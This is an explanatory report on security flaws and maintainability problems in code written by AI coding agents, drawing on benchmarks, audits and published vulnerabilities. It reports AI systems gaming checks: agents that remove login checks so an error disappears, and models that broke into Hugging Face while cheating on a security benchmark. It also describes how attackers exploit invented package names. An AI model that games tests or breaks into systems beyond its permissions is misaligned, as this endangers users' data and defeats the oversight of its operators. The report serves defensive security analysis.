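Models do well where the same safe technique works everywhere. A parameterised query, for instance, prevents SQL injection wherever the input came from, because it sends the input to the database separately from the command. The model only has to use one every time. Cross-site scripting often has a similar solution, because most web frameworks have a function that displays text without running it as code. Vonk attributes the recent gain to models using such functions more often.

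No equally common habit prevents log injection. Avoiding it requires knowing whether text came from a user and whether other code has already removed the line breaks. Veracode argues that today's models can't follow data through a program in this way. Its tests are weak evidence for such a general claim, because they give models only a function to complete, whereas an agent can read the rest of the program. Fable 5.1 did follow code across files when it found the problem with Home Assistant's log. Log injection also tends to do less harm, since a forged log entry misleads whoever reads the log, while SQL injection can expose a whole database.

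Short functions can also make a flaw look simpler than it is in practice. One of the Endor Labs tasks concerns html-sanitizer, a library for removing dangerous code from web pages. The library searched the text for dangerous characters before converting unusual characters to their standard forms. An attacker could write a script using the wide versions of `<` and `>` found in East Asian fonts, which the search ignored and the conversion then turned into ordinary `<` and `>`. A programmer could use the safe display function everywhere and still make this mistake.

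### How much did models improve in October?

The rise from 56% to 62% is hard to reconcile with Veracode's other figures. Veracode's test has the same number of tasks in each class, so the average of the four classes should equal the overall average. Vonk calculated that the four classes averaged 50.4% in October. The same calculation gives 49% for both spring and July, so by this measure models improved by little more than one point.

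A change in the group of models may explain much of the difference between July's 56% and October's 62%. Veracode described the July figure as the average across more than 100 models since the tests began, while the October figure matches the average of the 18 models on its new leaderboard. If Veracode calculated the figures this way, it compared recent models with a group that included much older ones. The 11 models it tested in July also averaged less than 56%, since the averages for large, medium and small models were all between 51% and 53%. The newest models may well be better, but these figures don't show by how much.

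The new top score is also only a modest improvement. Veracode (2025) reported that GPT-5 Mini had already reached 72% in its October 2025 tests, although Veracode's announcement gives the previous high as 68%, July's best score. The new leaders are one point ahead of GPT-5 Mini, a small model that is a year older, and that difference is less than one task in 80.

Some differences between models are large enough to matter. In July, models that reason step by step before answering averaged 56%, and the others 51%. Models built specially for programming did no better than general ones. The programming language mattered more than either. In October, models wrote Java without a flaw 31% of the time, compared with 57% to 64% for the other three languages. Veracode suspects that models learned from large amounts of Java code written before modern security practices, but it has not tested this explanation.

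### Why the figures differ so much

To compare the three projects, it helps to turn all their results into the share of code that had a flaw.

| | SusVibes | Endor Labs | Veracode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Add a feature to a large project | Add a feature to a large project | Complete one function |
| Who wrote the code | Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent | Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 18 models without tools |
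| Advice on security | General reminder | Follow good practice | None |
| What detects a flaw | Tests | Tests | A scanner |
| Share with a flaw | 79% of working code | 57% of working code | 38% of all code |

Agents with tools and a security reminder did worse than models with neither, most likely because of the choice of tasks. Every feature in SusVibes is one where a programmer made a security mistake that got into a real project. Such features are harder to get right than most, so results on them don't show how often flaws occur in ordinary work, such as changing the layout of a page.

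Veracode's average depends just as much on which flaws it chose to test. Models usually avoid the classes of flaw tested in half of its tasks and usually introduce those tested in the other half. If Veracode replaced log injection with a class as easy to avoid as weak cryptography, the average of the four classes would rise by nearly 19 points without any change in the models.

Security tests and scanners make different errors. The tests in SusVibes run the code, so a failure usually means the old flaw is back. But they check only for that flaw, and a solution that passes could have a different one. A scanner covers any code that matches its patterns, but it can miss flaws and raise false alarms. It may also warn about code that no attacker can reach, like the fixed command that Copilot wrote for hysteria2.

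None of the three projects had people write code for the same tasks. SusVibes uses features where the human version had failed, so that version would score zero on the security tests by design. An agent that avoids the flaw in 43% of its working solutions hasn't necessarily done better than human programmers, because other people given the same request might also have avoided it. A fair comparison would give the requests to programmers who don't know the projects' history. Without that comparison, these studies can't settle whether generated code is less secure than human code.

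Both companies also profit if generated code looks dangerous. Veracode's July announcement follows its findings with a list of remedies that includes the company's own products, and the page with Endor Labs' leaderboard advertises a security tool for coding agents. Endor Labs' results deserve more trust because the leaderboard builds on a published academic benchmark and the company explains individual cases in enough detail for others to dispute them. SusVibes itself comes mainly from university researchers, although one author works for HydroX AI, which helped pay for the study.

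The results are most useful for code like that in the tests, which handles passwords, permissions, uploaded files or text from strangers. Even the best agents of 2026 leave flaws in such code often enough that passing the functional tests is no reason to skip a security check. The same rates shouldn't be applied to everything an agent writes. If an agent makes 1,000 changes, 50 of them involve this kind of code, and 57% of those 50 have a flaw, the team has about 28 vulnerable changes to find, not the 570 it would get by applying the rate to all 1,000. The share of changes that involve such code differs between companies, and benchmarks can't measure it, though audits of deployed applications at least examine code that people chose to ship.

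## Securing whole applications built by agents

SusVibes and Veracode tested single features or functions within an existing design. An agent that builds a whole application also chooses which requests need a login, where to store passwords and which database queries a visitor's browser can make. One bad choice here can expose every user's data, even if each function is secure on its own.

### An audit of 200 live applications

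Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, looked for security flaws in AI-built applications published online. They searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code and of Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions, and found 74,800 repositories. After removing tutorials and very small or very large projects, they kept those in which AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits and lines. This left 9,041 applications, 96% of which were web applications. The median application had 8,254 lines of code and took just over eight days from first commit to last.

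About 11% of the web applications were online, and the researchers picked 200 of those at random. Two AI agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, running models from different companies, each audited every selected application twice, once with each of two sets of security instructions. The audits produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates and dropping flaws that AI hadn't introduced left 2,125 candidates. Another agent then checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw and tried a harmless attack on the live site, which cut the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers examined every remaining candidate and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

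Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw, and the median number of flaws in those 182 was six. The researchers rated two thirds of the flaws high or critical. One healthcare provider's platform exposed a large amount of customer information.

The 91% also includes milder faults, such as poor logging of security events, so the figures for the three most common classes are more informative. Broken access control, which lets people see or change things they shouldn't, affected 64% of the applications. Injection affected 54%, and authentication failures, such as faulty logins, affected 52%.

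The audits probably didn't miss much. Two outside security researchers reviewed 20 of the applications without seeing the reports, and found nothing new. The label "vibe-coded" is more doubtful, because the study measured who wrote the code, not whether anyone read it. An application would still count as vibe-coded if an engineer had carefully reviewed everything Claude wrote. Deng and colleagues didn't check how much review took place, but they think such short projects left little time for it, which is plausible for 8,000 lines in eight days.

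### Would people have done better?

The study included no human-built applications, so it can't show that agents are worse at security than people. Small sites that amateurs build by hand might be just as insecure. Deng and colleagues cite figures from OWASP, an organisation that tracks web security, in which only 3.7% of applications had broken access control. But those figures cover other kinds of software and used different methods, and the researchers warn against a direct comparison. A fair test would run the same audits and manual checks on small sites that people launched before coding agents existed.

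The closest thing to a comparison is in *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real work with coding agents. The study ran Semgrep, a static analysis tool, on projects before and after each commit. Vibe-coded commits added 0.47 security warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits by people alone and 0.15 for those that people and agents wrote together. Since the last two rates are close, the difference may have more to do with how closely a person was involved than with who wrote the code. However, the warnings are not confirmed flaws, and people may vibe code different kinds of software from the kinds they write themselves.

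*Can AI find and repair insecure code?* summarises a study that, by contrast, judged AI code about as likely to be vulnerable as developers' own. The researchers confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code that developers had obtained from GPT models. Many of the pieces were fragments, though, and examining a fragment can't show whether the whole application checks who is logged in.

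### Broken access control at Lovable

The best-known security flaw in AI-built applications is CVE-2025-48757, which affected sites made with Lovable. In a traditional web application, the browser requests data from a server, which checks who sent the request before querying the database. In many Lovable applications, the page in the visitor's browser queries the database directly, through a service such as Supabase. Visitors can edit any request their browser sends, so the database itself has to check what each visitor is allowed to access.

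Row-level security lets a developer attach a rule to a table, which the database then applies to every row for every request. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* gives the example of a table of user profiles with a rule that a person may read a row only if the user ID in it matches their own. Someone who requests all the profiles then gets only their own row, whereas without any such protection they would get everybody's.

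Many Lovable sites had no rule or a faulty one. In March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked at Lovable's competitor Replit, examined Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turns LinkedIn profiles into web pages. Palmer (2025) reports in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that editing one request was enough to download the email addresses of about 500 users. He and a colleague then wrote a script to try the same thing on 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. It worked on 170, about 10%. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid services. The script tried only requests from each site's home page, so it would have missed anything behind a login.

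Outsiders could sometimes change data too. When Palmer returned to Linkable in May, the site seemed to protect requests made by logged-in users, but deleting the login information from a request removed the protection. Palmer added a record marked "paid" without paying anything.

Nobody would have noticed this by using the site normally, because the page requested and displayed only the visitor's own data. Supabase deliberately makes the access key in each page public and relies on row-level security to limit what it can do, so the key wasn't the problem, although Palmer suspected it at first.

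Palmer worked for a competitor and had a reason to publicise the flaw, but an engineer at the software company Palantir found it independently. Lovable disputes that the flaw is its own, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database. That may settle who is liable, but customers who can't program are unlikely to know that the rule exists, and the people whose phone numbers leaked never agreed to this arrangement.

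### How the flaws get in

Deng and colleagues read the code, comments and commit history behind each of the 1,186 flaws they studied and sorted the causes into eight types. They grouped these types into memory defects (14% of the flaws), objective defects (23%) and knowledge defects (63%).

| Class | What happened | Example | Share of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A safeguard reached only part of the code | New routes check for a key, but 11 older ones don't | 9.3% |
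| Memory | A postponed task never got done | The login page doesn't check passwords | 4.2% |
| Objective | The design suited a demonstration | The browser stores secret tokens in a form anyone can decode | 14.7% |
| Objective | A bug fix removed a safeguard | A second login route with a built-in password avoids a login error | 8.4% |
| Knowledge | The code broke a rule that nobody had stated | Outside text goes into a page without any filtering | 55.5% |
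| Knowledge | The agent left a step to the user | A user published database backups on GitHub | 6.1% |
| Knowledge | The agent relied on an invented fact | The code calls an encryption function that doesn't exist | 1.1% |
| Knowledge | The agent followed an unsafe instruction | A simple letter-shifting code "protects" a published key | 0.8% |

The login page shows how a memory defect arises. The database had no column for passwords yet, so the agent left a comment to add the password check later, with the words "For now, just log them in". Nobody added the check, so anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that user. Searching the code for phrases such as "TODO", "for now" and "demo" takes seconds and would have found the comment.

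Objective defects arise when an agent aims to get something working quickly. For example, it may clear a login error by removing the login check, and the person testing the application sees only that the error has gone.

The call to a nonexistent encryption function is a knowledge defect that would normally crash the program and be noticed. Here, the surrounding code caught the error and kept storing secrets without effective encryption. This is a dangerous form of the overly broad error handling that Liu and colleagues often found.

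These classes are less certain than the flaws themselves. The researchers rarely had the original prompts, so they could recognise an unsafe instruction only if it survived in the project's files. When a check is missing and no comment explains why, it is also hard to tell whether the agent lost track of the rule or never applied it. The largest group, unstated rules, may include some cases of each.

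### Better prompts, models and harnesses

To learn what would have prevented the flaws, Deng and colleagues chose 70 of them, restored each project to its state before the flaw, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. They started with a medium-strength model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and a short request like one a non-expert might write, then changed one thing at a time. Each row below covers 210 runs, three for each flaw.

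| Change | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Security instructions added to the harness | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Detailed technical prompt | 45.7% |

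Asking for production-ready code more than halved the failure rate, at no cost. So did the security instructions, a ready-made set that anyone can add to a harness. The researchers didn't try the two together. The stronger model did no better than the medium one, with 55 failures against 54. Asking for a review or for tidy code made too little difference to rule out luck.

Security hints helped far less in SusVibes, where the flaws were subtler, than in Deng and colleagues' study. Many of the flaws in that study were basic omissions, which a model can often avoid once the request makes clear that the application is more than a demonstration.

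The worst result came from the detailed technical prompt. The researchers concluded from the agents' logs that agents followed such prompts more literally and used less judgement about security. This seems to conflict with Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, which recommends more detailed instructions. Both could be right if the kind of detail matters. If a prompt specifies the database and the layout but omits permissions, the agent may treat permissions as outside the job.

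In 90 of the 434 runs where a flaw came back, the agent had written about the risk, often in a warning or recommendation, but left the flaw in. Somebody should therefore read an agent's closing remarks even if they read none of its code. In 22% of cases, three identical runs didn't all have the same outcome, so a feature that was safe when the agent first wrote it may not be safe after the agent rewrites it.

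### Published vulnerabilities from AI tools

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, which tracks publicly disclosed flaws in AI-written code, listed 78 cases between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, 43 of them high or critical in severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

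For each public security advisory, the Radar looks for the commit that fixed the flaw, traces the repaired lines back to the commit that introduced them, and checks that commit for an AI tool's signature. If it finds one, a language model assesses whether that commit caused the flaw.

The Radar can miss a flaw at each stage. Many flaws never get a public advisory. Of the 46,831 advisories scanned, only 24% came with a fix that the Radar could trace, and Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* notes that it can't cover closed-source code. Developers can also delete the signatures. OpenClaw, an AI agent project that relies heavily on vibe coding, has more than 300 advisories, but its developers had removed most of the signatures and the team could confirm only about 20 cases. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the Radar, told Infosecurity Magazine that the true number across open-source software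 was probably five to ten times higher than the Radar's count, or 400 to 700 cases.

Georgia Tech SSLab's count almost certainly leaves out more cases than it wrongly includes. The lab calls the count "a strict lower bound", which is slightly too strong because the model used to judge the cases can wrongly attribute some to AI.

The count can't show how risky AI code is. Its 78 cases are about 0.7% of the advisories with a traceable fix, but that small share isn't reassuring, because flaws can sit in old code for years before anyone reports them. The rise since January has several possible causes, including more AI code, more signatures and more people looking for flaws.

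Zhao also worries that millions of developers using the same models will end up with the same bugs, so an attacker who finds one can search for it everywhere. Palmer's script ran this kind of search on Lovable apps.

### Before the first prompt

Anyone who puts an AI-built application online should first write down who may do what. For a returns page on the web shop, where customers can look up orders and ask for refunds, these rules fit in a small table.

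| | Read orders | Request refunds | Approve refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | No | No | No |
| Customer | Own orders | Own orders | No |
| Support staff | Any | Any | Up to €100 |

This takes ten minutes and covers broken access control, the most common class of flaw in the audit at 29% of the total. It does not cover injection or leaked passwords, and it protects only what the team remembers to list. If the page later lets customers upload photos of damaged goods, the table needs another column.

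The table then goes into the prompt, along with a request for production-ready code and a few general rules. One such rule is that the server or the database must check every permission, because visitors can change anything in their own browsers. Deng and colleagues' results suggest that such a prompt will prevent many flaws but not all, since the flaw came back in one run out of nine even with the best prompt they tried.

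### Packages and credentials

Most applications rely on packages, which are code that other people publish for reuse. Agents choose packages as well as write code, and some of the packages they choose have known flaws. A dependency scanner catches these flaws easily by comparing each package and its version with lists of published vulnerabilities.

The dependency scanner won't help much if the agent has made up a package. Models sometimes write a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. Usually the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But an attacker can find out which names models tend to invent and publish harmful code under one of them. The installation then succeeds, and the scanner doesn't flag the new package because nobody has reported it yet. So someone should check not only that each new package exists, but also who publishes it, how old it is, how many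 people use it, and whether its documentation matches what the agent is using it for.

Invented facts of all kinds caused only 13 of the 1,186 flaws in the audit, partly because most such inventions break the program and get fixed. A fix may come too late for a team that installs the wrong package, since harmful code can run during installation.

Agents write credentials (passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other systems) into code, and users publish files that contain them. In one audited project, the agent exported backups, assuming the user would keep them out of the public repository. The user published them, including customers' email addresses and scrambled passwords.

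Secret scanners search for text that looks like a credential. They work well for keys with a recognisable beginning, but they would probably have missed the key in the last row of the failure table. Its owner had told the agent to shift each character by one or two places, so the opening of an OpenAI key, "sk-proj", became "ul-qtpl". An attacker could easily undo the shift, because the application had to contain the instructions for undoing it. Scanners can also raise false alarms about keys that are meant to be public, such as Supabase's.

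If a real key has leaked, the owner has to cancel it and issue a new one. Deleting it from the current code isn't enough, because Git keeps the old versions.

It also helps to check which files a release contains. *VibeGuard* (2026) cites a leak from Claude Code that was caused entirely by the packaging settings, even though all the application code was correct.

### Scanning the code

Static analysis can find dangerous patterns such as SQL injection, but it is bad at finding missing access rules because it has no information about who should be allowed to read, for example, a customer's order.

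Lovable added its first security scanner in April 2025, after Palmer's report. According to Palmer, it checked only whether a table had any access rule, not whether the rule was right. A rule that let everyone read everything would have passed. Waseem and colleagues reported that by the end of the year Lovable's scan used language models and could apply fixes itself, but they didn't measure how well it worked.

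Two scanners can catch more flaws than one because each has its own list of patterns. Ideally, one reads the code and the other sends attacks to a running copy of the application, which can expose faults in settings that don't appear in the code. Using more than one scanner takes more time, however. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* used several, and sorting real flaws from false alarms by hand became the main bottleneck of the study.

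### A second model as auditor

A language model can look for missing rules as well as dangerous patterns, especially if it has the table of permissions. It should review the code in a new conversation, not the one in which it wrote the code. When Deng and colleagues only asked the agent to review its own changes, the flaw came back almost as often as before. A model from another company is a sensible choice because it may not miss the same flaws.

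*Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports that three models from 2025, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, each found between 44 and 46 of 56 confirmed flaws, or about four-fifths. A year earlier, the detection rate was about half. Scanners had already found all 56 flaws, so the test can't measure how many flaws a model would find that scanners miss.

Newer auditors do better, and Deng and colleagues' four combined audits found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice site. The models may have learned some of these flaws in training because Juice Shop is public, although some of the flaws became public later. Auditing each of the 200 real applications took an average of 39 minutes of computing time and 14 million tokens, which most companies could afford before a launch.

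False alarms are the main drawback. In the GPT study, one file contained a single harmless line that wrote to an error log, and the models reported several possible weaknesses in it. In the audit of live applications, only 56% of the 2,125 distinct candidates were real. But most of the false ones were eliminated when an agent had to work out an attack and try it, and the human reviewers confirmed 92% of the candidates that remained. A team should therefore ask its auditor to demonstrate each flaw on a test copy before a person reviews it. This step may discard some real flaws that are hard to exploit, so a person should still check serious claims about payments or personal data even if the attack fails.

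### Attacking the application

Finally, the tester tries to break the rules in the table. Seven of its nine cells contain a limit, and each limit becomes a test. The tester creates two customer accounts, logs in as the first, and requests an order that belongs to the second. They then try to approve a refund as a customer and a €101 refund as support staff.

The tester has to send these requests directly, because the page shows each person only the buttons they may use. The tester should also repeat every request with the login information removed, which is how Palmer got past Linkable's protection. The tests should run on a copy of the application with invented customers, so that a successful attack does no harm.

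These tests catch broken access control whatever caused it, without anyone having to read the code. They can miss routes the tester doesn't know about, such as the 11 old ones in the audit that still worked without a key. An agent can list every route in the code and write a test of each one for each kind of user. With 40 routes and three kinds of user, that makes 120 tests, which run in minutes. The team should run them again after every change, since 8% of the flaws in the audit came from fixes that weakened an existing safeguard.

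Someone with security experience should still check the code that handles logins or untrusted input. Zhao singles out these two areas and advises reviewing them as one would a junior developer's work.

### AI auditors and human code

The same kind of AI audit also finds serious flaws in software that people wrote. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck traced 1,061 published vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a programme for finding flaws with AI, produced more than 23,000 findings, 126 of which had led to published vulnerability entries.

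Vulnerability counts rose sharply over the summer. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 high and critical vulnerabilities from notable organisations in July, five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. CyberScoop reports that Microsoft's July update listed a record 622 vulnerabilities, three times the previous record, set in June. Much of the code in such products predates coding agents and had already been through years of human review.

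APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes the increase partly to AI, but also to organisations clearing backlogs and open-source projects getting close attention for the first time. Either way, the flaws existed before anyone counted them, so passing human review was weaker evidence of security than many engineers had assumed.

Attackers can use these models as well. In July, OpenAI reported that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. The models combined at least three previously unknown flaws. Attacks on published flaws are also coming sooner. For half of the flaws that attackers use, the first confirmed attack now comes within 80 days of publication, down from 120 a year earlier. A thorough audit now takes less than an hour of computing time, so the owner of a small application can no longer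 count on a missing access rule going unnoticed and should run an audit before an attacker does.

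## Judging whether the code can be maintained

Code can work and be secure but still be hard to change. If the web shop decides next year to add prices in pounds, the time needed will depend on how the code handles euros. The most direct way to measure maintainability is to time another developer making the next change, but most studies count static-analysis warnings instead.

### Timing the next developer

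Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested maintainability directly in *Echoes of AI*, an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, producing 39 solutions with AI and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received a randomly assigned solution from the first phase, written by someone they didn't know, and extended it without AI.

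The developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and the others took 173. This difference is uncertain because individual times varied widely, up to 13 hours. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 56% of the time (p = 0.56).

The paper's abstract mentions "a modest speedup" that wasn't significant, while the results section describes the data as consistent with no effect, which is the better summary. A further analysis of code by habitual AI users estimated a 76% probability that AI had made the next developer faster. That probability fell below 40% when the researchers started from a pessimistic assumption about AI, so the result depended heavily on their assumptions.

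The experiment doesn't show that AI-assisted code is just as easy to maintain, either. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second phase, and with 75 they could reliably detect only large effects. A 38-minute slowdown on a 173-minute task would be 22%, which most companies would care about. About half of all participants also took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates. People who preferred AI used it in the first phase, so the two groups who wrote the code differed in more than their tools. For example, the AI group included more Java beginners.

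The researchers also scored the code with CodeHealth, a measure from the software company CodeScene, where the lead author works. AI-assisted code led to slightly higher scores, but the difference was significant only when habitual AI users had written the code.

The larger limitation is that participants worked in late 2024, mostly with GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and nobody handed the whole task to an agent. Four people in the AI group came close to today's way of working. They added more than 2,000 lines each, and one added 10,788, while nobody without AI added more than 660. Borg and colleagues name this kind of bloat as a risk that their experiment does not rule out. No comparable experiment has yet timed people changing code that an agent wrote on its own.

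### What AI-signed commits leave behind

Liu and colleagues studied more recent tools and far more code, but they counted warnings. For each of the 302,579 AI-signed commits, they ran static analysis on the changed files before and after the commit. They then matched warnings that appeared in both versions with the same rule and message at about the same line. An unmatched warning in the old version counted as fixed, and an unmatched warning in the new version counted as introduced if it was on a line the commit had changed. For example, if a file had ten warnings before and eleven after, and nine matched, the commit had fixed one issue and introduced two, provided both new warnings were on changed lines.

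The 484,366 introduced issues came from only 27,677 commits, or 9.1% of all commits in the study, an average of 17.5 each. A few very bad commits probably raised that average, because a single mistake can set off many warnings. The share of commits that introduced issues varied by tool, from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, but Liu and colleagues caution that people may use the tools for different work.

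Code smells made up 89.3% of the issues. The most common was overly broad error handling, followed by unused variables and unused function arguments. These smells vary a lot in how much work they cause. An unused variable wastes a few seconds of a reader's time and can often be deleted automatically by a tool, while an error handler that hides a damaged file can waste days. The number of warnings is therefore not an estimate of future work.

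Of the 464,900 issues that the researchers could follow, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. The share was similar for issues less than three months old (21.3%) and more than nine months old (22.8%). Developers may remove most issues within weeks and leave the rest, although the older issues also come from earlier tools. An issue counts as gone even if somebody deleted or rewrote the whole file for another reason, so developers deliberately fixed fewer than 77%. The researchers checked 99 issues by hand and found that about 86% were real and about 85% were correctly labelled as surviving or gone.

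AI-signed commits also clean up old code. They fixed 439,817 smells and introduced 432,748, a net reduction of 7,069, or less than 2%. However, the method favours AI. An unmatched warning counts as introduced only if it is on a changed line, but it counts as fixed wherever it was. If a commit moves old code so far that its warning no longer matches, the method records a fix and no new issue. A few thousand such cases would reverse the result, so it is safer to say that the commits introduced about as many smells as they fixed. They introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed, and they also introduced more errors that could crash a program than they fixed.

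People also leave unused variables behind, and Liu and colleagues had no human comparison group, so these figures don't show whether AI writes worse code than people do.

### Projects before and after Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) covers 806 open-source projects before and after a Cursor configuration file appeared in them, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers matched these with 1,380 similar projects that had no such file. If complexity rose in both groups over the same months, they attributed only the extra rise in the first group to Cursor.

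Development sped up a lot, but only briefly. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as expected, and commits rose by 55%. In the second month commits were up by only 14.5%, and after that there was no significant gain. Static-analysis warnings rose by 30% on average and code complexity by 42%, and both stayed high after the gain in speed had faded.

Much of this increase came from the projects having more code. In a second analysis that adjusted for each project's growth, adopting Cursor had no separate effect on warnings but still raised complexity by 9%, so the new code was probably somewhat more complicated than it would have been without Cursor.

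A drop in speed two months after developers adopt Cursor is weak evidence of technical debt. More complex projects did add fewer lines later, but He et al. estimate that complexity would have had to rise by about 300% to cancel the gain from Cursor, and it rose by 42%. They think it likely that many developers became frustrated and used the tool less.

These were mostly small projects, with a median of three contributors, and volunteers can drop a tool more easily than employees can. Some of the comparison projects must have used AI too. Complexity rose even more in projects where Cursor's users wrote most of the code, which makes it less likely that something else caused the rise.

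### Copies of the same code

Engineers who worry about agents' code usually mention duplication first. An agent that hasn't found the team's existing function for calculating tax will write another one.

In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) had Cursor build ten applications of 8,594 to 28,505 lines. One researcher planned each application with Cursor, tested every feature and reported errors, but wrote no code. On average the applications met 91% of their requirements. CodeScene's tool found 1,305 design issues in them, the largest group being 383 cases of duplicated code.

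One Chinese vocabulary application has a quiz with easy, medium and hard levels. Cursor wrote a separate method to generate the quiz at each level and three more to generate the answer options. The six methods contain about 150 lines of duplicated code and only 30 unique lines. Users wouldn't notice the duplication, but a developer fixing a bug in how the quiz picks its words would have to fix it in three methods.

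Duplicated code adds risk as well as work, because a change has to be made in every copy. If a developer or an agent has a 95% chance of finding and correctly updating any one copy, the chance of getting three copies right is 86%, and with six it falls to 74%. A missed copy keeps the old behaviour, and if no test covers it, a customer may be the first to notice.

It is less clear that agents duplicate more code than people do. Kashif et al. had no human-built applications for comparison, and their sample prompts include requirements for working features and a modern design, but not for reuse. He et al. estimated that duplicated lines rose by 7% after projects adopted Cursor, but the increase could have been due to chance. However, *More Code, Less Reuse* found more redundancy in agents' changes than in people's.

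### Functions that keep growing

Needless complexity tends to build up over several changes, so a study of single changes can miss it. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave agents 36 programs to build in stages, 196 in all. At each stage, the agent received new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. Later it must add support for JavaScript and C++, then more advanced kinds of search, and finally support for Go, Rust and Java. If it wrote every part of the first version to handle only Python, it has to rewrite much of that code to add the other languages.

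The researchers tracked what they call structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. They weighted each function by

cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, which weighs 160, and ten small functions that weigh 8 each. Erosion is 160 out of 240, or 67%. If the next feature goes into another small function, erosion falls to 65%. If the agent instead adds 21 lines and four more paths to the big function, that function weighs 220 and erosion rises to 73%.

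Erosion rose in 77% of the runs, and the share of duplicated or needlessly wordy lines rose in 75.5%. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as wordy as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. The open-source projects also got worse over time, but less often and more slowly.

Prompts asking for better code reduced its initial wordiness by up to about a third, but the code then got worse at the same rate as it did without them, and each stage cost 12% more on average. A standing instruction to write clean code therefore doesn't replace checking each change.

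The comparison with people is rough, because small command-line tools built from scratch differ from established projects. By default, the agents were also told only to solve the problem. Models differed widely, which suggests that the decay isn't inevitable. Erosion averaged 76% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 49% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also passed the most stages, but it passed every test at only 14.8% of them, and no agent got through a whole problem without a failure. Newer models have come out since.

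### Why the code is as it is

Static analysis can't measure the third worry, that nobody will know why the code is the way it is. Suppose an agent learns while testing that the shop's payment provider rejects a second request within two seconds, and adds a short wait. The reason is in the conversation, which nobody keeps, and the code contains only an unexplained delay. Six months later, another agent is asked to speed up the checkout and removes the delay.

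People also forget their reasons for writing a line of code, but their colleagues can often ask them about it. Borg and colleagues call for research on "cognitive debt", which builds up as developers put less thought into the code they produce. No good measurements of it exist yet. Whether a team must understand its own code also matters when it decides who should review what.

### Will agents do the maintenance?

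Some engineers reply that these worries applied when people changed the code. They say an agent can update six copies of a method without getting tired, read a 200-line function in a second, and rewrite the code if it gets too bad. He et al. concede part of this point, because researchers designed complexity measures for human-written code, and the scores may be unfair to code that machines write and check.

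If the reply is right, agents should do as well with code that agents wrote as with code that people wrote. Two experiments from 2026 tested this.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes in each sequence twice, once starting from the developers' code for the earlier changes and once from their own. The task and tests were the same both times, so any consistent difference came from the inherited code. Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

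Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. The gap was 14 points when success also required passing every test from the earlier changes. The table shows where the gap came from.

| The agent's own earlier code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already failed an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
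| Passed every earlier test | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The agent's earlier code was as good a starting point as the developers' code when it worked, but the agents hardly ever repaired it when it didn't. Part of the gap in the second row comes from the scoring, which counts an old failure against the new attempt. But the agents also completed the new task itself 7.6 points less often in those cases. In one project, an agent's code split its input into lines incorrectly. The agent reused that logic for the next feature and failed again, but it succeeded when it started from the developers' version.

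This is good news for teams with thorough tests. The agents in the experiment never saw the tests that their earlier code had failed, and their changes stayed in place despite the failures. A company would normally keep those tests in the code base and refuse to merge a change that failed them. The result is less comforting for a team with weak tests, because it can't tell which row of the table describes its code. Neither model was among the strongest available, so better ones should fail earlier tests less often.

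### When passing the old tests isn't enough

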